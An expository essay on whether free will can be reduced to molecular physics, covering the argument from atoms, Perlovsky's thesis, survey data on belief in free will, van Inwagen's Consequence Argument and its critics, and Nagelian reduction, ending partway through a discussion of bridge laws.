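# Can free will be reduced to the physics of molecules? The reductionist argument and the replies to it

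## What the question means

Free will is the ability to choose between available courses of action and to control what one then does. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether people have it. One old reason for doubt is that people are made of atoms and molecules, which obey physical laws and don't make choices. It can seem to follow that people don't make choices either. This argument from atoms has defenders and opponents among both scientists and philosophers.

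Suppose a host offers a guest tea or coffee, and the guest takes tea. We would ordinarily say that she likes both, remembers that coffee in the afternoon keeps her awake at night, and decides on tea. The John Templeton Foundation (2020) describes a similar case, in which someone decides to pick up a cup of coffee and unreflectively believes that the decision was up to them. A neuroscientist would describe the guest's choice differently. Light from the two pots excites cells in her retina, activity spreads through the visual cortex to regions at the front of the brain that take part in planning and control, and cells in the motor cortex send impulses down the spinal cord to the muscles of her arm. A chemist could describe the same events at a smaller scale, without using the words "tea" or "prefer". Sodium and potassium ions cross cell membranes, transmitter molecules drift across the gaps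 between nerve cells and bind to receptors, and filaments of one protein in her arm muscles slide along filaments of another.

Scientists disagree about whether physics leaves room for free will. The astrophysicist López-Corredoira (2016), in *Against free will in the contemporary natural sciences*, argues that present-day science poses no obstacle to reductionism, and that quantum indeterminism does not help, since an event can be undetermined without being free. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) argues that physics cannot disprove free will in any meaningful sense, and that science itself would be impossible if people could not choose rationally between rival explanations. The two works disagree less directly than it seems, because a good deal depends on how free will is defined. López-Corredoira takes it to mean an individual who transcends nature, while *Physics, Determinism,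 and the Brain* takes it to mean the ability to choose on the basis of coherence and evidence. A person might well have this ability without transcending nature.

### Free will, determinism and the mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Most early modern philosophers thought it included both the freedom to do otherwise and the power of self-determination. For the guest who took the tea, this means that she could have taken the coffee instead and that taking the tea was her own doing.

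Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when a football game starts on television, to show why this alarms people. Ted's thirst and his pleasant memories of other Saturdays look like good reasons for getting a beer, but if someone explains his trip by the state of the world in 1900 plus the laws of nature, he starts to look like a marionette. Determinism differs from fatalism, the thesis that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. It also does not imply predictability, because no intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power to work out that world's future. Whether determinism is true remains in dispute.

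Determinism alone also does not imply that nobody is free. That conclusion requires incompatibilism, the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Compatibilism is the view that it can. The Stoics held an early version, in which everything has determining causes, but an act is up to you when it results from your own choice and not from outside compulsion. Later compatibilists such as Hobbes added an account of the freedom to do otherwise. On this account, the guest was free to take the coffee if she would have taken it had she preferred it. Critics including Kant and Thomas Reid objected that it is no use that she would have acted differently with a different will if she could not have had a different will. Incompatibilists who believe that people do have free will, and therefore reject determinism, are called libertarians, a name unrelated to the political party.

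Monism is the view that mind and matter are one kind of thing, and dualism is the view that they are two kinds that follow different laws. A dualist can answer the argument from atoms simply by saying that the guest is more than her atoms. A monist must find another reply or accept the conclusion.

The mind supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same colors and shapes as the original, because these supervene on the molecules. It differs in price and in who painted it, because these also depend on the history of the canvas. Similarly, whether a guest's taking tea is a courtesy to a host who is short of coffee depends on more than the state of the guest's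 body. The physical facts on which an act supervenes therefore have to include its surroundings and past. With that allowance, almost everybody accepts some form of supervenience, including dualists, who can hold that laws of nature tie each mental state to a physical one.

### Three claims about molecules

People who say that "we are only molecules" usually mean several things at once. *Scientists say free will probably doesn't exist, but urge: "Don't stop believing!"* (2010), a Scientific American column by the psychologist Jesse Bering, quotes two examples. In the first, Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that a person's joys, memories and sense of free will amount to the activity of a great many "nerve cells and their associated molecules", and that our choices are already predetermined. The second is a sentence that Roy Baumeister and his colleagues gave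 to participants in an experiment, which says that whatever people do results from earlier events and can in the end be understood through "the movement of molecules". Crick goes from what we consist of to what fixes our choices, and Baumeister's sentence goes from what fixes our actions to what would explain them, but the second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first in either case.

Composition, the most modest of the claims, is the view that a person consists of molecules and nothing else. Ordinary scientific monists accept it. By itself, it leaves open how the molecules behave and what a science of molecules could explain.

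The fixing claim is that molecular facts fix everything a person does. It has two readings, which are often confused in the argument from atoms. The first is supervenience, the view that the molecular facts at a given moment fix what a person is doing at that moment. The second is determinism, the view that the molecular facts of a century ago, together with the laws, fix what a person does today. The followers of Epicurus accepted something like supervenience but rejected determinism. They held that atoms fix the behavior of everything made of atoms, including human souls, but that atoms occasionally swerve slightly from their usual paths. The reverse is also possible. Minds could be non-physical and still follow strict laws of their own, in which case determinism would be true in a dualist world.

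The most demanding claim is that one could derive the guest's choice of tea from the laws and facts about molecules. Reduction means deriving the laws or facts of one science from those of a more basic one. Philosophers agree that reduction requires supervenience, but supervenience does not in general guarantee reduction. In metals, for example, natural law ties electrical conductivity to thermal conductivity, so that neither can differ without a difference in the other, yet neither property logically entails the other. Deriving a decision would also require bridge laws, which link terms such as "prefers tea" to molecular terms. These may be hard to find if many different molecular states can produce the same preference (philosophers call this multiple realizability).

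So someone can accept that the guest consists of molecules, and even that molecular facts fix what she does, and still deny that anyone could derive her choice from molecular laws. Whether she would then have any freedom is a separate question, because if determinism is what threatens free will, being unable to derive her choice does not obviously remove the threat.

### Perlovsky's thesis

*Free Will and Advances in Cognitive Science* (Perlovsky, 2010) is one attempt to infer free will from the failure of reduction. Leonid Perlovsky, of Harvard University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, works on mathematical models of the mind. He put the paper online in December 2010, and the *Open Journal of Philosophy* published it in February 2012.

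Its thesis is that science should keep to monism, the view that mind and matter are one substance, but can still accept free will. On this account, the mind fundamentally works by what Perlovsky calls dynamic logic rather than by classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Dynamic logic is a process that starts with vague mental representations, which are stored patterns that stand for objects, situations or ideas and at first partly fit many things. The process adjusts them step by step until they fit the data crisply. The case for reducing decisions to physics is then said to fail because it consists of logical arguments, while the idea of free will sits high in a hierarchy of ever vaguer representations.

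Perlovsky rejects both dualism and reduction, which is an unusual combination. Many people who want to save free will from physics turn to dualism, but he thinks this is a mistake because no scientific principle separates the laws of spirit from the laws of matter. As far as he can see, the only way to draw the line is to call whatever science explains today material and everything else spiritual, and every new discovery would then move the line. He rejects reduction because nobody has ever derived the higher workings of the mind from physics in a model with testable predictions, and he holds that no scientist should accept a purely logical argument in place of such a model.

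Perlovsky accepts composition (he writes that humans are collections of atoms and molecules) and rejects derivation. He is less clear about fixing. He defines monism as the view that material processes in the brain produce the states of the mind, which is consistent with the fixing claim, and he does not argue against that claim. He also uses "free will" in different senses. Much of the time he writes about the experience of being free, which people have when they rearrange the furniture in an office but not when their eyes register a color, or about free will as an idea that cultures hand down. People could have both the experience and the idea without having the capacity to choose and control.

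### What philosophers and scientists believe

Perlovsky begins by claiming that most contemporary philosophers and scientists do not believe that free will exists. The claim matters to the paper because he treats this disbelief as a puzzle and looks for its psychological causes. His only reference for it is Bering's column, which contains no poll of either group. The column is about experiments on how people behave after reading that free will is an illusion. (In one of them, students who had read Crick's passage cheated more on an arithmetic test.) According to the column's title, scientists say free will probably doesn't exist, and Bering plainly leans that way. But according to its text, most scientists in the area "aren't terribly concerned over whether or not free will does or doesn't exist".

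PhilPapers' *Free will* gives the results of two large surveys of professional philosophers, the first carried out in 2009, a year before Perlovsky's paper. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each answer.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.1 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Libertarianism | 13.8 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
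| No free will | 12.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The 2009 survey had 931 respondents, and 1,758 philosophers answered the question in 2020. The last column covers a wider population than the first, so the increase in libertarianism from 13.8 to 18.8 percent does not show a real trend. Among comparable departments, its share fell slightly. A compatibilist holds only that free will *could* exist in a deterministic world, but the question offered "no free will" as a separate answer, so it is fair to count most compatibilists as believers. On that count, nearly three in four philosophers believed in free will in 2009, and about one in eight denied it. Perlovsky's claim is therefore far from true of philosophers. Compatibilists, the largest group, also reject the assumption that determinism is the opposite of freedom, which he adopts without comment in his summary of the scientific case against free will.

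Scientists' views are harder to count. Graffin and Provine's *Evolution, Religion and Free Will* (2007), published before Perlovsky wrote, reports a poll of eminent evolutionary scientists, 149 of whom replied (55 percent of those who received the questionnaire). They were given two options, both of which granted that heredity and environment determine all organisms. Even so, 79 percent chose the option that humans still possess free will, and 14 percent chose the option that they do not. In the same poll, 73 percent said that organisms have only material properties. Graffin and Provine were surprised by the support for free will, and suspected that respondents had confused having free will with making choices, which animals also do. They may have, which would be a reason to give their opinion less weight, but not to count them as disbelievers.

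The newest survey is much larger. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 2,657 neuroscientists surveyed in April and May 2025. Of these, 17.5 percent agreed that people lack freedom of action because the nervous system determines what they do, and 59.3 percent disagreed. On a separate question, 23.5 percent leaned toward calling brain processes deterministic and 44.4 percent toward calling them indeterministic.

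These numbers may not be representative, because only 1.39 percent of the researchers who received the invitation responded, the respondents were disproportionately male, senior and Western, and people interested in the mind-brain problem were probably more likely to reply. The statement also gives a reason for denying free will, so someone who rejects free will on other grounds might disagree with it. Still, the sample would have to be badly skewed to produce a figure of 17.5 percent if most researchers rejected free will. Nobody seems to have polled scientists in every field, and it is still unknown whether most physicists in particular reject free will.

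In the same survey, 63.6 percent of the neuroscientists agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain. Since 59.3 percent disagreed that humans lack freedom, at least a fifth of the sample must have both agreed with the reduction and disagreed that humans lack freedom. Agreeing that mental activity reduces to the brain does not yet mean agreeing that anyone could derive a decision from the laws of molecules. Lay people tend to combine these beliefs differently. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, a survey of 1,800 people in the United States and Singapore, found that belief in free will was more closely associated with belief in a non-physical mind than with any view about determinism. Perlovsky wants free will without dualism. Many neuroscientists already accept that combination, but a good number of them see no need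 to give up reduction for it. Navarro-Peña and colleagues suggest that these respondents may hold inconsistent beliefs they have never compared, or may be separating levels of explanation, with determined neurons at one level and persons who choose at another. Agreement scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

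## The argument from atoms, premise by premise

Some scientists have argued at length against free will, and most of their arguments involve atoms or molecules. In his book *Free Will* (2012), the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris imagines trading places with a murderer, atom for atom. He concludes that he would then be that man, with no extra part of himself left over to resist the impulse to kill. The biologist Jerry Coyne defends a different thought experiment in "Brother Blackford responds to me about free will" (2012), a post on his blog, *Why Evolution Is True*. He imagines returning someone to the moment of a decision, with every molecule where it was. Coyne says she has free will only if she could decide differently this time, and he thinks she could not. In *Determined* (2023), the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky traces human acts back through the seconds, years and centuries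 before them. He challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron whose activity is independent of that history.

With the steps that its defenders sometimes leave out, the argument from atoms goes like this:

1. People are collections of atoms and molecules.
2. Atoms and molecules obey physical laws and have no freedom.
3. What the molecules do fixes what the person does.
4. The physical laws are either deterministic or partly random.
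5. If the laws are deterministic, nobody can ever do anything except what they actually do.
6. If the laws are partly random, chance settles whatever the laws leave open, and nobody controls chance.
7. Therefore, nobody has free will.

Perlovsky reports nearly the same argument, including both the deterministic and the random case, and adds his own comparison. If biology could explain our highest values, then chemistry and eventually physics could do so too, and the laws governing the mind would be no different from those governing a leaf in the wind. This sounds worse than it is, because things governed by the same laws can have different abilities. For example, a pocket calculator obeys the same laws as a leaf but can also add.

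The defenders do not all mean the same thing by the conclusion. López-Corredoira defines being free as being the first cause of one's choices, starting from nothing. He writes that "the presence of laws is the absence of free will", so on his definition the first two premises are almost enough to establish the conclusion, and it hardly matters whether the laws are deterministic. He thinks other definitions are shallow, since an uncaged animal is also free to do what it wants. But most people who believe they could have ordered coffee do not believe they created their own wishes from nothing. If free will does not require that, the conclusion also depends on the other premises.

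### From parts to wholes

People often shorten the argument to its first two premises and the conclusion: atoms have no freedom, people are collections of atoms, and so people have no freedom. This version is invalid. It commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have or lack a property because each of its parts does. Water is wet although no single water molecule is, and a bacterium is alive although none of its atoms are. *No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, discusses an example from the philosopher Christian List: a single atom in the Mona Lisa's smile has none of the features of the whole picture.

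Some inferences from parts to wholes are good. If every atom of a body is inside a room, so is the body, because that is what it means for a body to be in a room. The same kind of inference fails for wetness, which depends on how large numbers of molecules cling to one another and to a surface. Choosing seems to be like wetness. It takes memory, some comparison of outcomes and control over muscles, and an atom has no parts that could do any of this. We would therefore expect atoms not to choose, whether or not people do.

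This does little to help the case for free will. The atoms of a teapot have no freedom, and neither does the teapot. Water is wet because of what its molecules do, and with those molecules in that arrangement it could not have been dry. López-Corredoira does not commit the fallacy. By reductionism he means that a whole is its parts *and their interaction*, and that any new properties of the whole derive from these. He can grant that people have many properties that atoms lack, but he asks whether the ability to act otherwise could be one of them.

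The repaired argument therefore drops premise 2 and relies on premises 3 to 6. It does not strictly need premise 1 either, since a non-physical mind would be no freer than a brain if molecules determined everything it did. Most importantly, the argument requires only that the molecular facts fix the guest's choice of tea, not that the choice be reducible to them.

Some versions assume much more than this. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (2023) defines reductionism as the view that the mind is identical with the brain or a part of it. It argues that, in classical physics, such a mind would affect the physical world but would lack free will, because it could not choose how its own state develops. In this argument, the mind has physical effects because it is identical with the brain. (Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, that physical causes leave no role for mental ones,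 is a separate worry.) The loss of free will comes entirely from the deterministic equations, and it would still follow if the brain merely determined the mind's state without being identical with the mind.

### The Consequence Argument

Premise 5 is the one compatibilists reject, so it needs an argument. The best known is the Consequence Argument. Carl Ginet published an early version in 1966, and van Inwagen (1975) developed it into its famous form in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*. According to the argument, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before we were born. We have no say over either, so we have no say over our acts.

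In a book of 1983, van Inwagen gave three formal versions. The third has received the most discussion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets it out line by line. It uses an operator, N. "Np" means "p, and no one has or ever had a choice about it". The box, □, means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then". Two rules govern N:

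- **Rule Alpha:** from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary, such as that two and two make four.
- **Rule Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. Suppose that the sun is going to explode and nobody has a choice about that. Suppose also that nobody has a choice about whether, if it explodes, life on earth ends. Then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

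Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, let L be all the laws of nature together, and let P be "the guest takes tea". Assuming determinism is true, the argument goes as follows.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | □((H & L) → P) | Determinism: the past and the laws together entail the act |
| b | □(H → (L → P)) | The same thing rearranged, by ordinary logic |
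| c | N(H → (L → P)) | From a logical necessity, by Alpha |
| d | NH | Premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past |
| e | N(L → P) | From c and d, by Beta |
| f | NL | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
| g | NP | From e and f, by Beta |

Nobody, including the guest, ever had a choice about whether she took tea. P could be any true sentence about what someone does, so the same result applies to every act.

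Van Inwagen's argument resembles the fatalist's but is more careful. The fatalist starts from a necessary truth: if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain. He adds that it is true, and concludes that it *must* rain, which does not follow. Van Inwagen claims only that nobody had any choice about which laws and which past there were. He never concludes that the guest's choice was logically necessary, since the laws and the distant past could have been different, and then she might have taken coffee.

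The argument can be applied to molecules by replacing P with a sentence M that describes what the molecules in the guest and her surroundings do. The same steps then lead to NM. If M fixes the fact that she takes tea, "if M, then she takes tea" is necessary, and one further use of Alpha and Beta leads to NP. *No Easy Compatibilism* uses this version of the argument against List, who thinks it a category mistake to mix claims about particles with claims about what people have a choice about. But such mixtures seem to make sense. For example, someone who presses a button at CERN may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in the collider.

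### The untossed coin

Rule Beta looks obvious, and for some years van Inwagen was nearly certain of it. In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. They first showed that anyone who accepts Alpha and Beta must also accept the principle of agglomeration, which says that N(p & q) follows from Np and Nq. Hausmann (2025) repeats the proof in *How to Make Beta Better*. It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. From this and Np, Beta yields N(q → (p & q)). From that result and Nq, a second use of Beta yields N(p & q).

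Now take a fair coin that nobody tosses, although someone could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. A person who tosses a fair coin does not control which side comes up, so nobody could have made it land heads. Nobody therefore has a choice about p, and the same holds for q. But someone did have a choice about whether p and q were both true, since tossing the coin would have made one of them false. Agglomeration therefore fails, and so does Beta, unless Alpha is invalid.

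Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the meaning of the operator. He now calls a truth *untouchable* if no human being has ever been able to do something such that, had they done it, that truth might have been false. With "might" in the definition, the coin is no longer a counterexample. Somebody could have tossed it, and it might then have landed heads, so "the coin does not land heads" was never untouchable.

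Hausmann shows that the repaired rule is valid, given standard principles about what would happen if something else happened. The main idea is easiest to see in a shorter argument that uses a variant of Beta due to David Widerker. A truth is untouchable if it would still hold whatever anyone did, out of all the things they are able to do. Suppose that H and L together are untouchable. Then if the guest did any of the things she is able to do, H and L would still hold. Since H and L entail that she takes tea, she would still take tea. So she is not able to do anything else.

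The new operator is somewhat odd. Hausmann points out that a barber who shaves himself counts as "able to falsify" every falsehood, including the falsehood that Caesar never crossed the Rubicon, which the barber had nothing to do with. This doesn't harm the argument, because H and L are true. Van Inwagen says he is less confident of the new rule than he once was of the old one, and Hausmann thinks he should be more confident. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) even defends the old rule, which holds on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. That theory implies that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" is true of the untossed coin. If it would have landed heads, then the person who could have tossed it could after all have done something that would have made p false.

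So the coin example refutes one formulation of the argument but does little damage to the idea behind it. A compatibilist needs another objection, and the premise left to dispute after the repair is that nobody can do anything such that the past or the laws might have been different.

### Determinism among molecules

The Consequence Argument shows at most what would follow if determinism were true. Premise 4 allows for deterministic laws and for partly random ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a further possibility, that the laws don't cover everything and some human actions fall under no law, not even a law of chance. Some libertarians have believed something like this, but physicists have found no such gaps in the behavior of molecules.

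In Newton's mechanics, a particle's mass times its acceleration equals the force on it, and that force depends on the positions and velocities of the other particles. López-Corredoira explains that the positions of all the particles in a closed system at every moment, past or future, are therefore determined by six numbers for each particle at a single moment, three for its position and three for its velocity.

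He calls determinism in classical physics irrefutable, which is a little too strong. The philosopher John Norton has described a dome on which a ball could rest at the top for any length of time and then start to roll without a cause, while still obeying Newton's laws. The dome needs a mathematically perfect shape that nothing made of atoms could have, so it matters more to the philosophy of physics than to questions about brains.

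A more popular reply appeals to instability. James Clerk Maxwell suggested that free will might act at points where a tiny fluctuation determines which path a system takes, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine later argued from such systems that classical physics itself is not deterministic. López-Corredoira replies that a single atom, too small for anyone to notice, may tip the balance, but that this atom still follows Newton's equations. He seems right about this, because an outcome can be inevitable even if nobody could have foreseen it.

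Molecules, however, obey quantum mechanics, and Newton's mechanics only approximately. The Schrödinger equation is deterministic: a system's wave function at one time fixes its wave function at every later time until somebody makes a measurement. On the usual interpretation, the result of the measurement is a matter of chance, with probabilities given by the wave function. On this view, nothing determines in advance when a radioactive nucleus will decay. But David Bohm showed in 1952 that one can interpret quantum mechanics without any chance in its laws, and no experiment so far has distinguished his version from the usual one. It is therefore an open question in physics whether determinism is true at the scale of molecules.

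It is also unclear how much quantum chance would affect what people do. In large collections of particles it tends to average out, so something in the brain would have to amplify it for it to influence behavior. López-Corredoira describes two candidates that other scientists have proposed. One is the membrane at the end of a nerve cell, which is only two molecules thick and helps control the release of transmitter molecules. The other is the microtubules, protein structures inside nerve cells whose state may depend on the position of one electron. Both proposals are speculative. Nerve cells do behave noisily, but the noise need not come from quantum chance, because heat would make molecules jostle one another in ways that look random even if Newtonian physics were exactly correct.

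### Chance and control

If premises 5 and 6 are both true, this uncertainty does not help the case for free will. Premise 6 covers the case in which molecular events are partly random, and its defenders can easily make it plausible. López-Corredoira gives the example of a robot that follows laws of chance but is still not free.

Van Inwagen calls this reasoning the *Mind* argument, after the philosophy journal where it often appeared. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), an article on a philosophy website, quotes his summary: if an act happens by chance, the person supposed to be doing it does not control it, and so does not do it freely. Some of the argument's proponents conclude that free will requires determinism.

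He also gives a thought experiment, which Peped quotes in part. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and her choice is undetermined. God then returns the universe a thousand times to its exact state just before she chose. She lies in some of the replays, say about half, and tells the truth in the others. Anyone watching would soon conclude that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. Coyne's tape is the same kind of replay, except that the outcome never changes. Coyne would deny that Alice is free if she did the same thing every time, but it is hard to see how doing different things would make her any freer. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo makes the related argument that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish the undetermined acts they call free from openly randomized outcomes that nobody would call free.

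Libertarians have several answers. The traditional one is that a person, rather than any event inside her, causes her choice, and that nothing causes her to do so. Many philosophers find this kind of causation incoherent, and others, including van Inwagen, doubt that it would give her control even if it existed.

Robert Kane's answer relies only on ordinary causes. He holds that a person's reasons cause her choice but only make it probable. His best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting and is torn between stopping to help and hurrying on. She is trying to do both, so whichever she does, she acts for her own reasons and succeeds at something she was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this partly answers the charge that she has no control. Kane also wants people to be the ultimate sources of some of their choices,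 but the encyclopedia finds him less successful there, because the woman's reasons also have causes, which go back to events she never controlled.

McCall and Lowe defend libertarianism with an example of slower deliberation. Jane is choosing between a camping vacation and a snorkeling vacation. She loves the smell of campfires but is afraid of rattlesnakes, and she adores snorkeling but *Jaws* left her afraid of sharks. With a friend's help, she gives a weight to every feature of each vacation and chooses on that basis. Both options remain physically possible until she phones her travel agent, yet McCall and Lowe call her decision "the antithesis of tossing a coin".

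An undetermined choice can be a reasonable one, and an act can still be a person's own when chance is among its causes. A golfer who sinks a putt has still sunk it, even if some random event in her arm could have made her miss. So premise 6 goes too far if it means that people never control anything that chance has affected. But it is unclear what Jane gains from indeterminism. Suppose that her weights favor the beach. If she would go to the beach in every replay, it makes no difference that she could have gone camping. If she would sometimes go camping with exactly the same weights, her weighing does not explain why she went camping those times. Jane may well be free, but her freedom seems to come from the weighing, which she could also do in a deterministic world.

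Under López-Corredoira's stricter standard, only the first cause of a choice is free. People are therefore not free when earlier events fix their choices, and a random event in the brain would not make them the first cause either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes compatibilists who use this dilemma to argue that the standard must be wrong. If nobody could meet it in any world, then our failure to meet it is not due to being made of molecules.

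### Abilities that nobody uses

Compatibilists reject premise 5. The oldest way to do so is to define ability with a conditional, roughly as Hobbes did. On this analysis, the guest was able to take coffee if she would have taken it had she tried. Both premises of the Consequence Argument are then true, because nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed, but the conclusion is false, because the guest would have got coffee if she had tried. Beta would therefore be invalid for a reason that doesn't involve coins.

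But the analysis gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a guest is so terrified of coffee that she cannot even try to take it. If she tried, she would succeed, so according to the analysis she is able to take it, but she plainly isn't. Keith Lehrer raised an objection of this kind in 1968, and even compatibilists have given up the simplest versions of the analysis. Incompatibilists also argue that Beta is more plausible than any such account of ability.

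Later compatibilists, such as Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. Likewise, a person can keep the ability to choose coffee while something prevents her from using it, or while the past and the laws fix that she will not use it. This account handles difficult cases better than the simple "if" analysis. But a guest locked in the cellar also keeps her general ability to pour coffee, and that is no use to her there. An incompatibilist wants to know whether the person could have chosen coffee at that moment, with everything as it was, and will say that the dispositional account does not address this question.

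David Lewis's reply, published in 1981, attacks the argument itself. Suppose that determinism is true and that Lewis did not raise his hand to vote at a department meeting. If he had raised it, the past or the laws would have had to be different. The incompatibilist infers that if Lewis was able to raise his hand, he was able to change the past or the laws, which is absurd. Lewis answers that this runs together two claims:

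- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law *would have been* different.
- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, he would thereby have *caused* a law to be different.

Only the second is absurd, and a compatibilist needs to accept only the first. On Lewis's theory of conditionals, if he had raised his hand, history would have been the same until shortly before his decision, and then some event would have occurred that our actual laws do not allow. Raising his hand would not have caused that event, because the event would have come first. Other compatibilists prefer to keep the laws as they are, so they have to say that if he had raised his hand, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang.

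Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do something, and B would be the case if I did it, then I can make B happen. The principle is false as it stands, because I can drink a cup of tea, and if I did, the sun would rise tomorrow, but I cannot make the sun rise. A defender could limit the principle to things that are not going to happen anyway. This would exclude the sunrise but still cover Lewis's case, where the two sides simply disagree.

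Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, defends the view that freedom is freedom to add to the past we already have, and tries to show what such replies commit their defenders to. Suppose that the past and the laws already settle that Tim will have three martinis at a party tonight. Tomorrow his friend Sophie, who believes in both determinism and free will, tells him that he ought to have stopped at two and that he was able to. Sophie must then believe that Tim was able to do something that he would not have done unless a causally impossible event had happened first. Van Inwagen is willing to call this an ability to work miracles. He also supposes that you believe in determinism and free will, and somehow know that you will say yes to an important question next week. A friend begs you to promise to say no. You want to refuse to promise, because you know that you won't say no unless something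 causally impossible happens. But by your own account you are able to say no, so it is hard to see what excuse you have for refusing.

Perhaps the excuse is just that one should not promise what one knows one will not do. Van Inwagen suggests how a compatibilist might accept the rest. The miracles would be tiny, nothing like raising the dead, and they will never occur, because the same past that determines that Tim will drink a third martini also determines that he will not use his ability to stop at two. An ability can be certain to go unused without being incoherent. A pane of glass may be causally determined never to break, yet it would break if somebody threw a brick at it. Van Inwagen claims only to have identified unwelcome consequences of compatibilism, not to have refuted it.

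The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when we ask what someone could have done. If we hold fixed all the laws and the whole past, including the state of every molecule, then in a deterministic world nobody could have done anything else. In ordinary life we hold fixed much less. When Sophie says that Tim could have stopped at two drinks, she has in mind that he was sober enough to count and that nobody was forcing him to drink. Compatibilists have to explain why that is the right way to ask the question and not just a convenient one. But incompatibilists cannot settle the disagreement by pointing to physics, because physics does not determine what "could" means.

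### Which premise each reply denies

The replies to the argument from atoms part ways over different premises, and some turn out to need more than they first offer.

| Reply | What it must deny |
|---|---|
| Dualism | Premise 1, and also premise 3 if the mind is to make a difference of its own |
| Libertarianism without a soul | That the laws are deterministic, and premise 6 |
| Lewis's reply and dispositional accounts of ability | Premise 5 |
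| Multiple realizability: many molecular states can produce the same decision | No premise, since none of them requires anyone to derive decisions from molecules; to save free will it must be joined to a denial of premise 5 or 6 |
| Higher-level causes: a person's reasons cause her acts | Premise 5, by holding that she can control an act, and have alternatives to it, even when earlier molecular facts fix it |
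| List's two kinds of possibility: a person may have several options where her molecules have one future | Premise 5 |
| Perlovsky's vague representations | Premise 3, or the use of classical logic to draw the conclusion |

Perlovsky's position is the hardest to place. He accepts premise 1, and he treats both randomness and determinism as the opposite of freedom, which leaves him little room to deny premise 5 or 6. He calls logical arguments about reducibility "plainly wrong", but he is criticizing a derivation that the repaired argument does not use. He could still deny that molecular facts fix what people do, but he would then have to explain how vagueness in the mind keeps the molecules that produce it from fully determining what people do. Or he could rely on his claim that classical logic cannot formulate the question of free will, in which case applying rules like Alpha and Beta to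 that question would be a mistake.

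## What a reduction of decisions would require

Perlovsky is right that nobody has derived a human decision from physics. But physicists have derived other things from the behavior of molecules, and one of these derivations helps show what is missing for decisions.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in 1961, which Butterfield (2012) explains in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*. To reduce a higher theory to a more basic one, we first add definitions, called bridge laws, to the basic theory for the terms that only the higher theory uses. If every law of the higher theory then follows by logic, the higher theory reduces to the basic one. Nagel also wanted the basic theory to explain the higher one, so he rejected definitions that just listed unrelated things. He accepted approximations, since a basic theory often corrects the higher theory slightly.

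Take the law that the pressure of a thin gas times its volume is proportional to its temperature. Physicists derive it from mechanics like this:

1. A molecule of mass m bounces back and forth between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. If its speed toward the walls is u, each hit on one of them transfers a momentum of 2mu, and the hits come every 2L/u seconds. The average force on that wall is therefore mu²/L.
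2. Add up the forces from all N molecules and divide by the area of the wall to get the pressure. The molecules move in all three directions equally, so the average of u² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. It follows that pressure × volume = N × m⟨v²⟩/3, where the angle brackets mean "average".
3. Add the bridge law: temperature = m⟨v²⟩/3, which is two thirds of the mean kinetic energy of a molecule (in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one).
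4. Therefore, pressure × volume = N × temperature.

The first two steps are mechanics and don't mention temperature, so without the third step they would give a result about molecules but no law about temperature. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, adds that the bridge law has a relative error of about 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. A single molecule has no temperature, a hundred molecules give an error of around 10 percent, and 10²³ molecules give an error of a few parts in a trillion.

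### The missing bridge law

To derive "she decided to take tea" in the same way, we would first need a law of psychology, perhaps that someone who prefers tea to coffee, believes both are available and has no reason to do otherwise will decide on tea. We would then need bridge laws for "prefers", "believes" and "decides". The first would have the form "a person prefers tea to coffee if and only if her molecules are in state X", and nobody knows how to specify X.

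Temperature can be defined by a short formula that uses only mass and speed, which mechanics already contains. No known molecular quantity rises and falls with a person's liking for tea. A definition of the guest's preference would also have to cover her past and surroundings, because it partly depends on them that the preference is for *tea*. The vagueness of "prefers" creates further difficulties. Exceptions to the psychological law, such as the guest who prefers tea but takes coffee out of politeness, matter less, because Nagel allowed for approximate reductions.

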